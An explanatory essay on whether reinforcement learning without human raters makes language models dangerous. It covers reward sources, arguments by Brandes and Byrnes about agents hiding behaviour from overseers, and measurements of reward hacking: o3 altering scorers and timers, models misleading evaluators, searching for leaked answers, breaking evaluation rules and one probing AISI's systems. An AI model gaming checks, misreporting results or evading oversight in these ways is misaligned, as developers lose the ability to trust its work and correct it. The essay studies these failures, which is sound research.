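# Reinforcement learning on language models without human raters: the risks, and whether debate shares them

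## How language models are trained by reward, and what human raters limit

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use this method after a much larger first stage of training on text. In the best-known version, the reward is based on the judgments of people who compare the model's answers and pick the better one. People are slow and expensive, which limits how much of this training a developer can do. Developers can now instead use a program that checks the answer or a second language model that grades it, and either can supply rewards as long as there is computing power to run it.

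Some researchers think it is dangerous to remove the limit that human raters place on training, because a model trained for very long may drift toward whatever raises its reward and away from what its developers wanted. Others think the danger depends on how the reward is produced, and that a reliable check, or a second model trained to find fault with the first, removes much of the danger.

### One step of training

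A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until those probabilities fit a huge collection of mostly human writing. To produce an answer, the model draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is already a policy, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000 tokens. A developer can therefore start with the pretrained model and use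 training to shift its probabilities.

One step goes like this. The developer takes a batch of prompts, has the model write several answers to each, and obtains a reward for every answer. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the developer then compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt, by computing an "advantage":

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

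Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers have an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all four answers had earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. This is why developers look for problems at the edge of a model's ability. For the Chinese model *GLM-5* (2026), its developers kept mathematics and science problems that their previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve.

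Two devices limit how far training moves the policy. The first limits each step. In GLM-5's version of the algorithm, the update gives no further credit for raising a token's probability past 1.28 times its old value, or for cutting it below 0.8 times. The second, used in many recipes, is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Only this penalty limits drift over a long run. To speed up improvement, GLM-5's developers removed the KL term from the algorithm they built on.

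The same training update works whether the reward comes from a person, a program or another model. The methods below differ mainly in the source of the reward.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a language model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then does the scoring, so the raters never see most of the answers their ratings help reward. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for the real goal of solving problems, and said that RLHF cannot run for very long before the language model learns to game the reward model.

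Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a language model. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces its first documented large-scale use to Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022. In Constitutional AI, a model received a prompt, two answers and a few principles written by people, and picked the answer that fitted the principles better. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices, and the remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

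Newer training methods often drop the reward model and use an AI judge's verdict as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) sampled a judge's verdict on each answer eight times and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six out of eight gave 0.75. Training never updated the judge.

A judge usually does better with a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. The judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the program multiplies each score by that criterion's weight and adds up the results to get the reward. Lambert's example is a request to a museum curator for five obscure artefacts. Some criteria are close to mechanical, such as whether the answer gives exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are matters of taste, such as whether the language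 stirs curiosity. Weights can also be negative. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the main criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 according to severity, certain mistakes subtract from the total, and the total cannot fall below zero.

A checkable reward needs no judge. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs tests on its code, and returns 1 or 0. Papers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers can produce the tasks in bulk. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, the group behind Alibaba's language models, describes a pipeline that takes a real change to an open-source project, restores the code to its state before the change, and keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. People still wrote the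 original fix, and someone had to decide that passing the tests counts as doing the job.

Self-play differs in that it specifies who the policy trains against, but not how the winner is decided. One model takes both sides of a game, and each side's reward depends on how the other does. Debate training is one form of self-play. In the Google DeepMind experiments, one set of weights both proposed solutions and criticised them, under two different prompts. If the judge's votes gave the proposer a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. In another form, the model invents problems and learns to solve them, so people no longer supply the tasks either. Both forms still need a judge or a checking program to decide who won.

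### Two senses of "open-ended"

People who worry about this training often call it "open-ended", a term they use in two ways. Nadav Brandes, in the essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), uses it for reinforcement learning that makes the underlying model more capable by rewarding solved problems. Brandes accepts RLHF that makes a model more helpful or better aligned, so long as it does not greatly increase what the model can do. This distinction depends on the purpose of the training, and it can be hard to draw because both kinds update the model in the same way.

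In the other sense, training is open-ended if it has no natural stopping point. A run on ten thousand mathematics problems that ends when the score levels off is open-ended for Brandes but has an obvious end. A run that refines chat style against an AI judge, month after month, has no obvious end, yet Brandes might not object to it. From here on, the term combines both senses and means reinforcement learning meant to raise capability, with no fixed end point and no limit set by human raters.

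### What raters limit

Human raters limit training in three distinct ways. A developer can buy only so many judgements, and people can judge tasks only up to a certain length and recognise good answers only up to a certain quality.

A training run of 1,000 steps with 512 answers per step would produce 512,000 answers. If a person judged each one in five minutes, the work would take about 42,700 hours, or 21 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Some runs may use more answers per step. GLM-5's developers report groups of 32 answers and batches of 32, which makes 1,024 answers per step if the batch counts prompts. A hundred raters could judge the 512,000 answers in eleven weeks, and a large company could pay them. But each step needs answers from the policy as updated by the previous step, so the computers would stand idle for about 26 minutes per step while the raters worked.

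Developers don't have people rate every answer during training. They train a reward model on a limited set of ratings, then use it for as many steps as they like. In RLHF, raters limit how often the developer can update the reward model. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. The developer can then collect new comparisons or stop. The algorithm would keep running without either, so the limit only works if the developer notices that the scores have become unreliable and cares about it.

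The length of what raters must read is a harder limit. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools over many actions, leaves a record of everything it did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 512 such attempts for one training step would take 25,600 hours, or nearly 13 working years, and 1,000 steps would take almost 13,000 working years, so hiring more raters would not solve the problem. Raters could look only at the finished product, but then the reward would carry no information about how the agent got there.

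Spending more on human raters does least to raise the quality of answer they can recognise. If a rater cannot tell a correct proof from one with a subtle gap, both get the same reward, however long the rater takes. Finding better raters helps only until the policy's work is beyond the best of them. AI judges have the same limit. Kenton and colleagues chose a judge weaker than the policy would become, because they expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next. That judge solved about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and passed it after a little training. Replacing people with a model therefore removes the limit on the number of ratings and much of the limit on length, but the judge's own ability still limits the quality of answer it can recognise.

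### What developers use AI judges for

By 2026, technical reports from several large developers describe using programs to grade what a program can check and AI judges for much of the rest. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's developers use simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, they replaced the conventional reward model with written rubrics and the policy itself as judge, and they also train its judging with reinforcement learning. The advantage they cite is that this needs only a small set of human annotations. It also means that one training process shapes both the answers and the standard for judging them, whereas Google DeepMind's judge is frozen.

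GLM-5's developers mix more sources. For reasoning tasks in mathematics, science and code, judge models or automatic evaluation systems return pass or fail. For general conversation, which they define to include factual accuracy, empathy, role-play and translation, they combine fixed rules, reward models and AI judges, reasoning that rules cover only what a rule can express, reward models are easier to game, and AI judges give noisier scores. They also use answers written by human experts as examples of style, because they found that training on model output alone drifts toward verbose and formulaic prose.

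The Qwen Team uses AI judges for web pages and interfaces because tests cannot measure the quality of a layout. One judge opens the page in a live browser and clicks through it as a user would. For long programming projects, where the specification leaves most details open, an AI evaluator inspects the finished code over several rounds, and the team uses its scores to choose training data. The team doesn't use human experts because their review "cannot scale", though it is faithful to what the user wanted and hard to game. They rate AI judges as scalable and faithful, but vulnerable to exploitation as the model being trained gets stronger.

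Price explains much of this. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. At those rates, the 512,000 judgements in the illustration would cost between about $500,000 and over $5 million with people, and at most about $5,000 with a model. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a similarly low actual cost of about $12 in total for the judging in a small run of 50 steps.

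Judging costs more when the records are long. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) reports that when a leading model has to read an agent's whole record and form an overall opinion, the judging often costs more than the rest of the training. The paper proposes using a smaller judge with a fixed rubric instead. In its experiments, small judges with rubrics gave a better training signal than leading models without them. The long-document study similarly uses GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, to score every criterion on eight answers per prompt. Each answer can be up to 65,536 tokens long, which would take a person over three hours to read.

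People are still involved in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to take on a growing share of it, and see the human role as designing the rules the judges work under, auditing the results and revising the design. Lambert adds that the large laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset, and that in some studies the best mix of human and AI feedback sends the hard comparisons to people and most of the others to a model.

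## The case that training without human raters is dangerous

Different writers stress different parts of this argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Human raters act as a brake. Their judgements go out of date as the policy changes, so a developer has to end the run or collect new ones.
2. Every reward that a program or an AI judge produces departs somewhere from what the developer wanted.
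3. The longer training runs, the more of these departures the policy finds.
4. Training can turn rewarded behaviour into a general tendency or aim. It does so in a model that is also learning to plan, and that no longer learns mainly by imitating people.
5. People see too little of the training to notice.

Faulty rewards and long training alone lead only to a bad product. A model that has learned to flatter its judge writes worse answers, and a developer who spots the decline can go back to an earlier version. The argument that training without human raters is dangerous also requires that the model acquire aims nobody chose and that people fail to notice. Most of the disagreement is about those two claims.

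### A ceiling or a brake

David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to do without human raters, whose judgement they call a ceiling on training. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a rater who scores an action before seeing its consequences will never reward a strategy better than the rater can appreciate. Their example of progress without that ceiling is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts with a proof checker.

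Silver and Sutton would replace the raters with "grounded" rewards, which are measurements of real-world outcomes such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. For a general assistant, they sketch a neural network that selects and combines these measurements to suit the user. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and the mixture would then be adjusted according to the user's reported satisfaction. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to the interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and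 How to Start It Again*.

Games suit training without human raters because winning is what the designer wants. Karpathy, in the remarks Willison quoted, asked what the equivalent of winning would be for summarising an article or telling a joke. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, raised the same problem in a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could score very high by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. Byrnes argued that letting the user's feedback set the mix of measures does not help if every available mix can be maximised in some similarly harmful way. The agent could also coerce the user into giving better feedback.

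Silver and Sutton expect people to notice signs of distress and correct the reward before much harm follows, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone over long periods. Byrnes grants that correction works today, when a developer can see an agent do something unwanted, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and making money, until an agent plans well enough to treat the developer's intervention as another obstacle and hide what it is doing. If Byrnes is right, a long record of successful fixes is little evidence that the next one will work. Less skilled agents might try to hide their behavior and fail, which would warn developers, but Byrnes thinks developers would train away the visible symptoms and carry on.

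One reader of that reply suggested that the problem might limit itself. A policy that games its reward stops improving at the real task, so developers would have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything very capable. Byrnes answered that a developer can withhold the reward until the work has been shown to succeed, for instance until the code has run in use. This would need training methods that can learn from rare and late rewards, which Byrnes expects any very capable system to have. Delaying the reward would remove the errors that cost the developer money, but errors that nobody ever discovers would stay in the reward, and those are the ones that matter for safety.

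### What imitation supplied

Brandes's worry in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* starts from pretraining. A model that learns to predict human text gains little from being better than the people who wrote it. It learns to predict one token at a time, so its training doesn't directly reward actions that help later. When it reasons in words, people can read the reasoning.

Brandes argues that reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards solving them, so human ability is no longer a natural stopping point. It also credits whole sequences. In the GRPO example above, every token in a correct answer gets the same advantage of +1, including the tokens of an early sentence whose only use was to set up a later step, so training directly strengthens planning. The written reasoning is now rewarded through the final answer. Text that looks like ordinary logic could carry extra information that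 only the model can use, and training would favour it if it led to more correct answers.

A machine-learning researcher in the comments asked why the point about planning would not apply to RLHF, which also scores whole answers. Brandes replied that planning helps a model solve complex problems much more than it helps it write a passage that a user will like, and that RLHF adds little ability in any case. This is a difference of degree that depends on how difficult the tasks are, not on who supplies the reward. By the same reasoning, Brandes should also worry about training in which human experts reward a model for finishing long engineering projects. Removing the raters matters to the argument mainly because it makes much more of this training affordable.

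Byrnes makes a similar argument about motives. Pretraining leads a model to imitate what it observes, so a model that has read how considerate people write will tend to write that way. An agent that learns only from reward doesn't imitate in this way. When it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream, but nothing about whether it ought to wait its turn. Byrnes therefore expects such an agent to be kind only while kindness helps it get other rewards, unless its reward function makes kindness rewarding in itself. Byrnes thinks that such a reward function probably exists, because something in the human brain does this job, but that nobody knows how to write it.

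Byrnes was writing about future agents and largely accepts, with some caveats, that present chatbots are as kind as they seem. In 2025 most of their ability still came from pretraining, and Byrnes saw bad behaviour growing along with the small share that came from reinforcement learning. On this argument, the danger from language models depends on the size of that share, and a developer who no longer has to wait for raters can increase it a great deal. Experiments are needed to test whether faults in a reward do spread into a model's general aims, and neither Brandes nor Byrnes offers one.

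### When the model sets its own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried a form of self-play in which one model both invents the problems and solves them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A correct solution earns 1. For inventing a puzzle, the model earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, or 0 if every attempt failed. A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. People wrote the instructions and the reward formula but supplied no problems or answers. Two models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points respectively across mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code.

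Zhao and colleagues raised a safety concern about their own system. At training step 132, a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote, while planning a puzzle, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment", reported several worrying passages from the same model, and concluded that the method still needs oversight. They also acknowledged that they had not worked out how to manage a self-improving system safely.

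The sentence is weak evidence that the model had acquired a new aim. The model had been told to write a puzzle that demands deep reasoning, as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and difficulty was one of the criteria. A model in the role of puzzle-setter could write that sentence with no aim beyond writing the puzzle.

The reward formula is a better reason for concern, because it counts the solver's failures whatever their cause. In a forum thread also titled *Absolute Zero*, one commenter suggested that the puzzle-setting role might find problems that are hard only because the solver is reluctant to do them, such as tasks that appear to help with hacking. Training would then reward the solver for overcoming its reluctance, and the change might spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. This is speculation, but it doesn't require the model to intend anything. Another commenter thought the problem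 was learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, which all reinforcement learning does, and that the model's control over its own tasks was irrelevant.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, give a formal account of why people might fail to notice a problem. They call a system open-ended if it goes on producing outputs that are both novel and learnable to an observer. "Novel" means that, for an observer who stops learning at time t, some later output will always be harder to predict than the ones before it. "Learnable" means that an observer who has seen more of the outputs predicts later ones better. They then define the estimated risk of an output A as

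R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm that A does and M_t is what the observer knows at time t. A safety check with threshold ε fails over time if the risk is at most ε for one future output and above ε for a later one. Approval of the system's early outputs then gives no assurance about the later ones.

The definition describes how a check can fail but does not prove that it will. Its "learnable" condition is somewhat reassuring, because people who keep watching keep improving their predictions. The account therefore supports checking a system continuously rather than approving it once and leaving it alone.

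Sheth and colleagues' argument also fits some kinds of training better than others. It concerns systems with no fixed objective, in contrast to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least helps people predict which behaviour will become common. Training against Google DeepMind's frozen judge is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Absolute Zero, where the tasks change as the model does, is closer to a system with no fixed objective, and so is DeepSeek's practice of training the policy's own judging. The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite come from agents already in use. In one, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

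*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for open-ended systems, but it describes solving these problems as part of the minimum specification for any such system worth building.

### Right answers, real actions and readable reasoning

Seth, a commenter under Brandes's essay, agreed with most of it but thought one distinction weakened the case for alarm. Developers were using reinforcement learning to get correct answers to questions, not yet to reward models for changing things in the world, and an agent rewarded for results in the world has much more to gain from acquiring resources or deceiving people. Brandes agreed that training on real-world results is far more dangerous than training on mathematics problems, which is more dangerous than plain language modelling. But Brandes expected training on real-world tasks to become common soon, and thought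 hard mathematics and coding could reward strategic thinking even without it.

Developers have since moved partly in that direction by training agents that use tools over long tasks. During training, these agents mostly make changes inside test environments, such as a copy of a software project, so a trick that works there does no direct harm. But unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent gets practice at acting on its surroundings and finding unintended routes to a reward. Seth's distinction still separates mathematics from agent training, but it is less reassuring about training as a whole than it was in 2024.

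Seth also expected people to turn any sufficiently capable model into an agent by prompting it to pursue a goal with tools, however the developer had trained it. He hoped developers would train in stages instead of applying unlimited training at once, so that at each stage a roughly human-level model that follows instructions could help them check the next one. Byrnes's warning about agents that plan around correction is directly relevant, because the plan depends on the helper being honest at the stage when its help first becomes important.

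The machine-learning researcher defended reinforcement learning on different grounds. Suppose a developer wants a model to do modular addition, such as finding that 6 + 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A large model can learn to give the answer at once, through internal computation that nobody can read. A smaller model can't do that, but it can learn to work the problem out in writing if training rewards the whole written solution when the answer is right. The researcher prefers the smaller model because it could not solve the problems before, so its answers probably depend on the written steps. A developer can test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer goes wrong. Paraphrasing the text during training also makes it harder for the model to use hidden codes.

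The example is hypothetical, and it is most convincing early in training. Reinforcement learning also updates the weights that do the model's unwritten computation, so over a long training run the model may come to rely less on its written steps, or may write them in a shorthand that people cannot follow. Another commenter compared the written reasoning to a projection of a process that remains as hard to see as before. The researcher agreed that written reasoning can't be assumed to be faithful, but considered faithfulness a more tractable problem than interpreting the internal computation of a very large model.

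Much of this dispute was about whether to compare systems at equal ability. The researcher would rather reach a given level of ability with a weaker model and more reinforcement learning than with a stronger model that does not reason aloud, but agreed that reinforcement learning makes any particular model riskier. Brandes rejected the comparison, arguing that the first priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of ability altogether. On that view, the weakness of systems without open-ended reinforcement learning is an advantage. The researcher replied that economic incentives would push developers to keep going regardless. Someone who agrees with the researcher about incentives can accept everything Brandes says about planning and still prefer the training that Brandes opposes.

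### Were human raters a safeguard?

These dangers matter less if training on human ratings was already teaching models to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using a standard training method and without deliberately encouraging models to mislead. One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the answers, and the other was to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests available, because they found that human evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests.

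Forty-five evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. With the reward model built for the questions, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. The trained models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

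In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll disputed this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. While trying to build on the work, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter as the answer about 98% of the time. They found that the training code cut the prompts with the stories to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model, which never saw the story, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. As a result, training could reward almost nothing except sounding persuasive.

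They then repeated the experiment on questions with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model and giving both sides the full story. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes, correctness stayed near chance. But the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness, so the original result also depended on something besides the missing text, perhaps the older model.

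The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis is also limited, because it did not repeat the human evaluations or the experiment with the task-specific reward model. It inspected only the programming task, where it found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts. The original study's first author explained that the missing story was deliberate, because judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The reanalysis replies that those judges had other help, and that the original paper had not mentioned the choice. It accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and notes that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

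The corrected experiment suggests that the information a scorer has matters more than whether the scorer is human. Ratings went wrong where the scorer lacked the information to judge correctly, and an AI judge without that information would fail in the same way. The post *compendium of problems with rlhf* also quotes an older warning that human raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", which is the kind of error a model can learn to exploit in training. Human judgement in the reward was therefore never much protection in itself.

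The protection came from pausing to collect new ratings, because somebody then had to read what the policy was writing. A developer with an AI judge can pause just as often, but nothing forces them to. In the earlier illustration of 512,000 answers at five minutes each, reading one answer in a thousand would take only about 43 hours. A sample of that size would almost certainly include a trick that appears in 1% of answers, but it would have only a 5% chance of including one that appears in 0.01%. The reader would also have to recognise the trick. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators who could run the code misjudged 45.7% of the trained model's programs, up from 31.3% before training.

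## The case for rewards a machine can check

A thorough set of tests would have caught the programs that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators, because wrong code produces wrong outputs when run on enough cases, however hard it is to read. If a policy can learn to mislead people and AI judges, developers have a reason to train it on outcomes that a program can confirm, such as a passed test, a correct final answer or a finished task.

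### What a program does better than a judge

If a program assigns the reward only by comparing two numbers, persuasive writing can't change the result. An AI judge reads the policy's text, so training can reinforce any wording that sways the judge.

According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), developers of coding agents rely mostly on rewards a machine can check, and this training scales because it needs no human judgement. The same output also normally gets the same reward every time, whereas an AI judge may accept an answer on six readings and reject it on two.

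For some tasks, machine checking also means that training is no longer limited by raters' ability to recognise a good answer. Confirming a solution is often far easier than finding one. A program can confirm that a timetable has no clashes, or that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before it, even if nobody on the project could have produced either.

Checkable rewards have contributed to large gains in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only rewards computed by rules. In January 2025 it reported that the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, had risen from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. In coding, METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on software tasks that take people about 11.3 hours. METR counted every cheating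 attempt it detected as a failure. Checkable rewards are only part of what produced GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody has built a coding agent of that kind on human ratings alone.

The best safety argument for rewards a machine can check is that their mistakes are easier to fix. When a test suite accepts a wrong program, a developer can run the program again, find the missing case and add it. If a judge prefers confident answers, a developer can't fix that by correcting a single line.

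### Where the check stops

A check is exact only about what it examines, and some checks examine much more than others. A proof checker examines every step, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A comparison of final answers ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. A test suite examines how a program behaves on the chosen cases. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a specification contains many requirements and the tests check a subset. Code can pass every test and still be insecure, or so tangled that the next programmer cannot safely change it.

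Agents add a further problem because they can run commands and edit files, which may let them find a copy of the solution or rewrite the tests or the scoring program. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that the ability to run code lets agents complete a task in many new ways that its designers did not intend.

The training update does not distinguish between these routes. If two of four attempts at a programming task pass, one through an honest fix and the other by exploiting a fault in the tests, GRPO gives both the same advantage and makes both more frequent. The problem is worse when a task is too hard for the policy. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth exploits the fault, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the exploit is the only attempt with a positive advantage, about +2.6. Developers choose problems near the edge of a model's ability,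 so this situation is probably common whenever the tests have faults.

### How often agents exploit the check

Early measurements come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which covers o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in AI, o3 hacked the reward in 39 of 128 runs, or 30.4%. The rate varied by task:

- 6 of 24 runs (25.0%) when o3 had to speed up a small program for a graphics processor
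- 12 of 28 (42.9%) when it had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems
- 21 of 21 when it had to make a language model's training script run faster

The methods included interfering with the timer, copying an answer the scorer had already computed, and altering the scorer so that it always gave full marks. On HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks, the rate was only 8 in 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggests the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. These figures are for an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar behaviour in the released version.

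Misunderstanding the user's intention does not explain all of this. After o3 planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On the training-script task, o3 planned a hack in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. Twenty runs are too few to rank these wordings, but none came close to stopping the behaviour. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores. It knew of only one person who had exploited a task in this way.

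Instructions not to hack seem to work somewhat better on later models. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 covers coding tasks that no honest solution can complete. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them, and 20.0% when told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In another case, Mythos Preview ran unchanged code repeatedly until it got a fast timing, and recorded the result in its notes as "same code, lucky measurement". The timer worked correctly, but the recorded time did not measure what Anthropic wanted.

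These rates come from evaluations, where the model receives no reward, so they reflect what it learned in training but don't show which part of training taught it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. It gives agents multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching service logs and speeding up code, and records whether they take improper shortcuts. Thaman tested 13 models, including two that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model whose contest scores rose steeply, did so in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four task families. Everything after pretraining differed between the two models, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model rewarded only for results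 learns improper ways to get them as well as proper ones.

Reinforcement learning does not inevitably lead models to take improper shortcuts at a high rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took none on Thaman's standard tasks, which Thaman attributes to a broader training programme that includes reinforcement learning. On harder tasks, the rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 22.3% for R1-Zero, 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to establish individually. Rates also jumped in sequences of five or more steps, where the fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check for itself.

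A model with a hacking rate of zero on one benchmark may still hack often on another. *SpecBench* (2026) reports hacking rates from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for the same Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that involve making heavily used programs run faster. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how they identify hacking, so neither the zero nor the 84.0% is the model's "true" rate. The gap between the measured score and the real one also widened as agents got more steps, which matters for long training runs.

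Gui tested whether models look for leaked answers even when there are none to find. The study gave eight models from Chinese developers 20 hard tasks drawn from three large open-source projects, after removing any trace of the solution and blocking the network. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, had one flagged action, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the study did not examine any training. It also counts as searches some actions, such as looking through system folders, that an engineer might take for innocent reasons.

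In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers security tasks where a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules. Every model tried to break the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates include failed attempts, and an automated monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks training details matter more. In one run, where a mistake had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

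### Finding the faults and repairing them

If errors in a check are easy to repair, the high rates of improper shortcuts in 2025 and 2026 may be due more to careless environments than to checkable rewards. Thaman tested this by tightening the benchmark. The hardened version varied intermediate results, verified each step, protected the files that scoring depends on and gave agents less access to other files. Across all models, the rate of improper shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success on the tasks barely changed, at 82.8% against 83.2%. Thaman expects diminishing returns from such fixes as models find subtler shortcuts.

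Hardening the environment has an advantage over punishing reward hacking. A developer could have a monitor look for hacking and lower the reward when it finds any, but METR warns that this also rewards the hacks that the monitor misses. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the fault and then repair the scoring program. In Gui's results, a sealed environment did not stop models that already had the habit of hacking. This does not count against hardening during training, because attempts in a sealed environment would earn nothing and training would stop reinforcing them.

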